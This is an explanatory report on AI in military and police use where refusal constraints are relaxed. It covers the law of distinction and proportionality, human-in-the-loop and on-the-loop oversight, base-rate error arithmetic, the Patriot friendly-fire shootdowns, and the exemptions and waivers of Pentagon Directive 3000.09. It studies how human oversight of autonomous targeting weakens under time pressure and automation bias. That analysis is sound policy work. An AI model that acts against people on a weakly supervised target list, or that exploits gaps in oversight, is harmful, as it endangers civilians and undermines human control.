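# Military and police AI with relaxed ethical constraints: how indiscriminate harm is guarded against

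## What is relaxed, and what takes its place

Militaries and police use artificial intelligence in weapons, in software that identifies targets or suspects, in robots and drones, and in language models much like those used in offices. The technology is often the same as in civilian products, but the rules differ. Companies design civilian AI systems not to help anyone hurt others. A military or police system has to help its users hurt or coerce some people while sparing everyone else, which is harder to build and much harder to check.

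Suppose a user gives a model an hour of drone video of a village and asks it to rank the people and vehicles as targets. A civilian model should decline whatever the video shows, even if the men in it are carrying rifles. Engineers call it a refusal when a model turns down a request because of its training or its developer's rules.

Now a defence ministry buys the same model with that rule removed for its targeting staff. The rule is a relaxed constraint, meaning one that the developer applies to civilian systems but has dropped or narrowed for an authorised military or police user. The model has to answer, and whether its answer is acceptable depends on what the men are carrying and on a lot that a camera can't show.

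Secondary controls then have to prevent the harm that the refusal was meant to prevent: human approval, limits on targets, testing, monitoring, contract terms and law. The residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain after all of them. A developer can also relax a constraint only partly, so that the model ranks vehicles but never people, or excludes anyone who is surrendering. Australian researchers proposed a minimum constraint of this kind in 2018, called "minimally-just autonomy", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. Under the proposal, a weapon would at least have to learn to avoid protected objects and recognise signals of surrender.

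### The law of war

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main written rules for attacks in wars between states. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but its core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution also bind states as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. In the village, the targeting staff may put a mortar crew on the list but must leave a shepherd off it. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so old footage of a man carrying ammunition may not make him a lawful target today. Attackers also must not target fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

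In war, the rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule applies even when the target is lawful. The model may have correctly identified an enemy commander, but attacking the house where he is sleeping beside nine relatives may still be illegal.

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or the expected civilian harm is excessive. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A model that ranks such targets by military value alone would put them in the wrong order.

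Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike civilians and military targets alike. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit its effects as the Protocol requires. The article's examples are attacks that break the rule of proportionality and bombardments that treat several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. The staff would be carrying out the second kind if they noticed that the model's top twelve entries all lay in one neighbourhood and shelled the neighbourhood.

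An attack that kills a civilian because of a single wrong entry on the list is not indiscriminate for that reason alone, though the Protocol sets no permitted error rate. Lawyers would look at whether the staff verified the target as far as they could and whether doubt remained. If a tool is inaccurate enough, an attack based on it alone is not really aimed at anything, but Article 51 sets no numerical threshold for this.

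### The law of policing

Police officers work under a stricter standard, usually stated in the terms of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. The Principles are not a treaty, though lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding, as Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* explains.

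Under Principle 9, officers may fire at a person only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. Even then, they may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Other principles require them to try non-violent means first and to give a clear warning where they safely can. A public emergency does not justify departing from any of these principles.

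Proportionality also means something different for police. Military commanders weigh expected civilian deaths against an expected advantage, but the Principles contain no such calculation for police, who must use no more force than the threat warrants.

If the same drone and model were used over a city street, the model might correctly rank a man with a rifle at the top of its list. Soldiers in a war may attack an enemy fighter even if he isn't threatening anyone, but the ranking alone doesn't justify police force against this man. The police need to know what he is about to do, whether anyone is in danger now, and whether he would put the rifle down if an officer told him to. A model trained to recognise fighters doesn't assess any of these things, and making it better at recognising fighters wouldn't change that.

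EU law draws a similar line between military and police AI. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, excludes systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The lawmakers' reason is that public international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Under the same recital, a military system that police use, even temporarily, falls under the Act, and the police force must make it comply. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, it is difficult in practice to distinguish national security, which is outside the Act, from public security, which is inside it.

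### How much the person does

Designers and regulators use three terms for human involvement in these systems. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the system. With a human out of the loop, nobody can do either once the system is active.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that such a weapon strikes when its sensors match a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. A person may still be "on the loop", meaning they supervise the weapon and can intervene. A model that ranks targets from drone video is instead a decision-support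 system, which suggests targets or suspects and leaves a person to decide whether to act.

The value of human approval as a safeguard depends mostly on time and information. The Cove describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 02:47 from a model supplied by an ally, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. The commander improvises, asks whose standard applies, puts a question to the allied staff and approves. The strike goes well. According to the article, published Australian doctrine contained no standard for that decision. This is one account rather than a measurement, but it suggests how weak a safeguard human approval can be.

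Governments have not agreed on what they want from the human operator. United States policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", NATO calls for appropriate levels of judgment and care, and 42 states told UN experts in September 2025 that they favour "meaningful human control". None of these phrases sets a minimum time for the operator's decision.

A human supervising from on the loop can also have too little time to intervene. *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, calls supervision and the ability to deactivate absolute minimum requirements, but says that even a design that allows timely intervention is "no panacea". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further, arguing that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control during use and that armed forces may have to run these systems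 at human speed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, mention it by name. Providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to stay aware of this tendency, override the output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Staying aware is a modest demand, but the article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for the police. None of these rules cover purely military systems.

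### The controls, in the order in which they act

1. Legal review. Before a state adopts a new weapon or method of warfare, Article 36 of the Protocol obliges it to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.
2. Testing. Engineers run the model on video for which they already know the truth, and count the fighters it misses and the civilians it wrongly flags.
3. Limits on target, area and time. Commanders confine the system to, say, armoured vehicles in one valley for two hours, away from any village.
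4. Human approval. A person looks at each suggestion and the evidence behind it, and accepts or rejects it.
5. Monitoring and abort. Someone keeps watching after approval and stops the attack if a school bus pulls up. Article 57 makes this a legal duty.
6. Investigation afterwards. Reviewers find out who died and why. In policing, Principle 22 requires an effective review, with a detailed report to the competent authorities after a death or serious injury. For military strikes, The Cove proposes a record of the model, its confidence score and the evidence that staff checked.

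Contract terms and the developer's usage policy, which sets out in writing what customers may do with its model, apply alongside all six steps. A model whose constraint had not been relaxed would have declined at the start. Now the first chance to decline a particular target comes at step four, and the decision belongs to a person. The United Nations principles rule out criminal or disciplinary punishment for police officers who refuse an order to use force contrary to those principles. Software needs no such protection, but it is also not under pressure from a superior, which is one reason it matters that refusal has moved from the machine to a tired officer at 02:47.

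The third control has the least specific law behind it. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that existing law already constrains autonomous weapons and bans inherently indiscriminate ones, but states disagree about which limits follow from it. In its position on these weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, for instance to places without civilians. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) again called for a treaty with such limits, and for outright bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

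States have not agreed to a fixed limit on area or time for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN review conference in Geneva gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. But the conference decides by consensus, so one country can block all the others; activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. For now, a commander who wants a fixed limit has to find it in national policy or write it into the orders.

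### What a one per cent error does

Error rates from testing are misleading when few of the people on camera are fighters. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are fighters, a system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

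Of the 2,780 people on the list, 980, or 35%, are civilians. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the system as 98.8% accurate, since it sorts 98,820 of the 100,000 people correctly, but the 35% matters more to anyone on the list. Given that share and Article 50's rule on doubt, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully strike from this list without further evidence on each person.

In general, let *b* be the share of fighters in the population, *h* the share of fighters that the system finds, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. The share of civilians among those flagged is then

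*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*].

The result depends heavily on *b*, which engineers don't control. With 500 fighters in the district instead of 2,000, the system flags 450 fighters and 995 civilians, so 69% of the people on its list are civilians. The same software can therefore do well near a front line and badly in a city. To bring the civilian share down to 1% in the original district, the developer would have to cut wrong flags from one civilian in 100 to about one in 5,400. A confidence score on the screen doesn't solve this problem, because 0.94 doesn't mean that 94 out of 100 such recommendations are right unless engineers have checked the scores against known outcomes in a similar population.

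Human approval can improve the list, but how much depends on the reviewers. If they remove half of the wrongly flagged civilians and no fighters, 490 civilians remain among 2,290 people, or 21%. If automation bias leads them to approve every name, the figure stays at 35% despite the human review. One officer spending ninety seconds on each name would need almost seventy hours to review the original list.

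## Patriot air defence in 2003: supervised automatic weapons that hit allied aircraft

Air defence crews often have much less than ninety seconds to judge a target. The US Army has used the Patriot system against aircraft and missiles since 1984, and its crews can set it to fire unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. No civilians died in these incidents, but the crews, like anyone who reviews a machine's choice of target, had to notice a mistake before the weapon hit.

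### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. In the station, two soldiers supervise the system and a third handles communications (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley describes how an engagement runs. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

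1. The radar detects an object and the computer follows it as a "track".
2. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It relies on the flight path and on identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
3. The crew compare the classification with whatever else they know, such as reports from headquarters.
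4. They apply the rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may fire.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator halts it.
6. The crew can still abort the missile in flight.

Semi-automatic mode therefore keeps a human in the loop, and automatic mode puts the human on the loop. Hawley objects that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence the engagement. Patriot's designers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to tell apart. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but reversed that policy in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control step by step.

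Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the British jet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, gives about one minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

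### Three incidents in eleven days

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

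Two days later, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed its radar with a missile. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) reports that nobody was hurt. US Central Command, which ran the war, called this incident and the loss of the Tornado "separate and distinct" but was considering changes to procedures, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. Like the Tornado's attackers, the F-16 pilot mistook a friendly target for a hostile one and had little time to check, though his weapon had no automatic launch mode.

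Commanders had meanwhile added the precaution of keeping launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its seeker near the supposed target, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18.

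The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns.

Central Command gave a different account of this case. In its version, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and concluded that the "missile" was heading for it. Each report reinforced the others. Either way, more people were involved than in the Tornado case, but they didn't prevent the error because all three posts misread radar tracks and so weren't independent checks.

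An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible either, according to Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

### What the inquiries found

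The British board listed many contributory causes for the loss of the Tornado. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The planners who wrote the return procedures hadn't accounted for the Patriot positions.

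The board also blamed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

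The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at all three incidents and reached similar conclusions. The main encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

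That ratio matters for the same reason as the share of fighters in the hypothetical district of 100,000 people. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of its aircraft, roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But American Patriot units carried out only eleven engagements in the whole war, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. A very low error rate per flight still meant a high error rate per engagement, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

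The Defense Science Board wanted better IFF, safe return corridors and more control for the operators. More operator control alone would have done little to protect the Tornado. According to the British account, the Patriot crew had about a minute, made a decision and followed the rules. They had no information that contradicted the screen. An operator's approval adds safety only to the extent that the operator has information that isn't in the computer, or has time to find it.

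After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect ended Patriot's role in the war. Fortunately, Iraq had already fired its last ballistic missile. This control would have prevented both shootdowns, but commanders could accept the loss of missile defence only because the threat had gone.

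### Why people supervise automation badly

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence commander at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

Its explanation begins with how automation changes the operator's job. People who run a system by hand have to keep track of the situation to do the work. A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and staying alert while nothing happens is tiring. When something goes wrong, supervisors are slower to notice and then need time to work out what is going on, which a Patriot crew may not have. People also learn to skip checks after long stretches without errors, and their skills fade from lack of use. Simulators help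 only partly, since the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are the hardest to train for.

According to Hawley, the Army made these problems worse. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the operators' training never covered this. Crews practised fixed drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held key positions. Hawley concluded that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. He also came to doubt that any training could make people reliable supervisors of a system this complex.

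This is a case study by an insider who had argued against automatic mode for years, not a controlled experiment. But he had written his warning in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, and later tests support it. The Army revised Patriot's software to address the problems of 2003, but Hawley reports that similar friendly-fire incidents were still far too common when it tested the new version with soldiers. A decade later they still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

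Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias came second to last, with an average of 3.0, while not fully understanding how the system works came top, with 6.9. The technical specialists were more concerned about automation bias than the others, so the researchers suspected that people need to know the system well to see the danger, but the groups were too small to test this. If the researchers are right, the operators most likely to over-trust the system are the least likely to report that as a problem.

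### Where automatic defence works

Hawley does not oppose automatic air defence. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who have to approve each shot can't keep up, and a crew that distrusts the system too much may let missiles through. Patriot's record in 2003 supports him. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

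Other weapons of this kind have been in service for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, lists among them the Navy's Aegis combat system and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range. Both can select and engage targets without a human decision under defined conditions. United States policy exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the extra review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

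The weapon's task reduces the danger because it partly limits what the weapon fires at and where. The weapon defends a ship or a fixed site, so it needs to react only to what comes towards it. Few other objects move like a ballistic or anti-ship missile, so these missiles are much easier to classify than a man with a rifle. There are few civilians in the air, and governments can close the airspace to keep them out.

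But these are mostly features of the weapon's surroundings, which can change even if the weapon doesn't. Patriot had a narrow task in 2003, but thousands of friendly jets flew through its field of view, some of them descending like missiles. A Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer made a similar error in a 1996 exercise, shooting down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Decades of service don't show that these weapons are safe unless we also know how often crews left them in automatic mode with friendly or civilian aircraft in range.

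### When people make the decision

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, rather than an automatic mode, authorised the missile launch during a fight with Iranian gunboats. His crew had identified the Airbus as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told him that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing. The crew had misread the data under stress. Specialists discussed the disaster widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot.

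Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Its crew took a Navy F/A-18 that was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. The two aviators ejected before the ship's missile hit, and both survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the Navy's investigators found, and much of it resembles 2003:

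- The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty didn't know that it wasn't working. The Navy later found the underlying software problem across the fleet.
- The data link through which ships and aircraft share positions kept dropping out.
- The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the group's attack on the Houthis the day before.
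- Other people called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or didn't hear them.

The investigators mainly blamed the captain, who had decided to fire, and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. The Navy had kept a person in charge of the launch, as the Defense Science Board had recommended for Patriot, but had not given that person a reliable way to tell friend from enemy, which the board had also asked for.

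Friendly fire over Kuwait destroyed three American F-15E jets during the American operation against Iran in 2026, according to congressional data cited in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). A ground-based air defence system was first suspected, but the Wall Street Journal's sources attributed the losses to a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers. The jets' six crew members all survived. Investigators were checking whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes and whether the two forces could talk to each other.

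## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Since November 2012, the Pentagon has had a written procedure, Directive 3000.09, for officials deciding whether the military may build an automatic weapon. These officials have far more time than a Patriot crew, which has a minute or less to catch such a weapon's mistake. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It is an internal policy rather than a law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

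The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and using autonomous weapons, and three senior officials must approve some of these weapons twice. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 by adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group that advises weapons programmes, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

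### Which weapons it covers

The rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not their force is lethal. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

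Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which steers the weapon over the last stretch. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. That chance depends on the surroundings as well as the missile. The Patriot missile that hit a Navy jet in 2003 had the wrong target in view when its seeker switched on.

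The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for AI software. A model that ranks people in a village as targets for an officer probably falls outside the directive, even if the officer approves every name. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update.

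### How much human judgment is "appropriate"

The directive requires designers to let the people who command or operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". Its reviewers look at the planning of an attack as well as the use of the weapon, so a commander who studies an area, picks a weapon and sets its limits may have exercised enough judgment before launch, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

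The directive requires that operators have controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI also require that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive has no separate rule for a weapon whose radio link the enemy has jammed, though an off switch may be of little use then.

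The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The directive sets no fixed limit on time or area, so the same rule covers a commander who intends the weapon to search one valley for two hours and one who intends it to search a province for two days.

### Tests without a pass mark

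The directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, including those that need no senior approval. Engineers first check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job. They then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for instance by jamming it or using decoys. They must look for unexpected behaviour, try to hack the weapon, and confirm that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

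Software updates require new tests to check that the safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether its surroundings have changed enough to require further testing. Such a rule would have been useful for Patriot in 2003, when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but does not state any. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A civilian model that refuses every targeting request achieves that lowest risk, so the definition in effect puts a relaxed constraint in writing.

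### The two reviews

Unless a weapon belongs to an exempt class, three officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it before fielding. Two officials are part of both groups.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
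| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow it |
| Harm to others | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can correct it quickly |
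| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development starts only after early design and technology work, so a service can do a good deal before the first review. Fielding means making the weapon available for operations rather than for tests or exercises, so a prototype sent to a war counts as fielded.

The officials approve a type of weapon for certain uses and do not review individual strikes. If a service later changes a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that the approval no longer covers it, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

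The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four classes of weapon from these reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
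4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming it.

These weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment. A weapon that selects people as targets by itself cannot be exempt, even if an operator supervises it.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, appears to fit the second class. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and both crews that shot down allied jets in 2003 intended to stop missiles. Limiting targets to missiles helps only if the weapon can distinguish missiles from other aircraft.

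### Two invented weapons

Suppose the Army wants an automatic gun to protect a supply depot where 300 soldiers work. Once a crew switches it on, the gun picks out small drones within two kilometres and shoots them down. Two soldiers watch a screen and can stop the gun.

The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets. It is exempt from review by the three senior officials because the soldiers can intervene, it fires only at drones, and it defends an occupied base against attacks that may arrive quickly or in large numbers. The programme office must document this conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. A medical helicopter landing at the depot would depend on the ordinary tests, the base's procedures and the two soldiers for protection from the gun.

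If engineers updated the gun to fire at the people launching the drones, it would lose its exemption. Regional commanders also need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it in a way that falls outside its class.

Suppose the Air Force wants a small drone that circles over an area of ten by ten kilometres for up to forty minutes, looks for mobile air-defence launchers and dives into the first one it recognises. The enemy jams radio links, so the drone has to work without one. Nobody has selected a particular launcher, and "launchers of this type" is a general class rather than a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous. Because it attacks rather than defends, no exemption applies.

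At the first review, the officials would examine whether the drone stays inside its square and gives up after forty minutes. They would also have to consider what happens if a launcher is parked beside a block of flats. The directive does not require the drone to recognise the flats, because the officials judge its design and planned use together. They could accept a drone that can't recognise flats if commanders use it only over empty desert. At the second review, they would check the results of tests with decoys and jamming, the crews' training, the final legal review and the monitoring plan.

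If senior officials approved the drone, it could attack a launcher without a person approving that attack. Adding fuel trucks to its targets would probably require two new reviews. If the designers instead gave it a video link and let an operator choose each launcher, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon and need no senior approval, as long as it had no setting that let it choose targets on its own.

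### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver clause does not cover the separate rules on testing, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Congress gets no veto, and the weapon may already be in use by the time the committees are notified.

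The duty also applies under any successor to the directive. But if the Pentagon exempted more weapons in a new version, it would need fewer waivers, and Congress would receive fewer notices.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to fire at, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter about the future. The chapter describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls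 for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't contain any.

None of this contradicts the directive, which already allowed autonomous weapons under supervision. But officially expecting the military to need such weapons goes further than permitting those that pass a review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of the directive. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for commanders to remain accountable. It does not specify which rules to keep or drop. Separate clauses cover how suppliers may limit their products.

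The memorandum does not mention human judgment. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could meet that definition. The Pentagon could therefore claim to have followed the order whether it kept the phrase about human judgment or replaced it with a weaker one.

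Searches up to early December 2026 found no version of the directive newer than the January 2023 text. Vincent (2026) didn't mention one either in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems. The lack of a published update is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, since it had revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public.

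### The case for speed, and the objections

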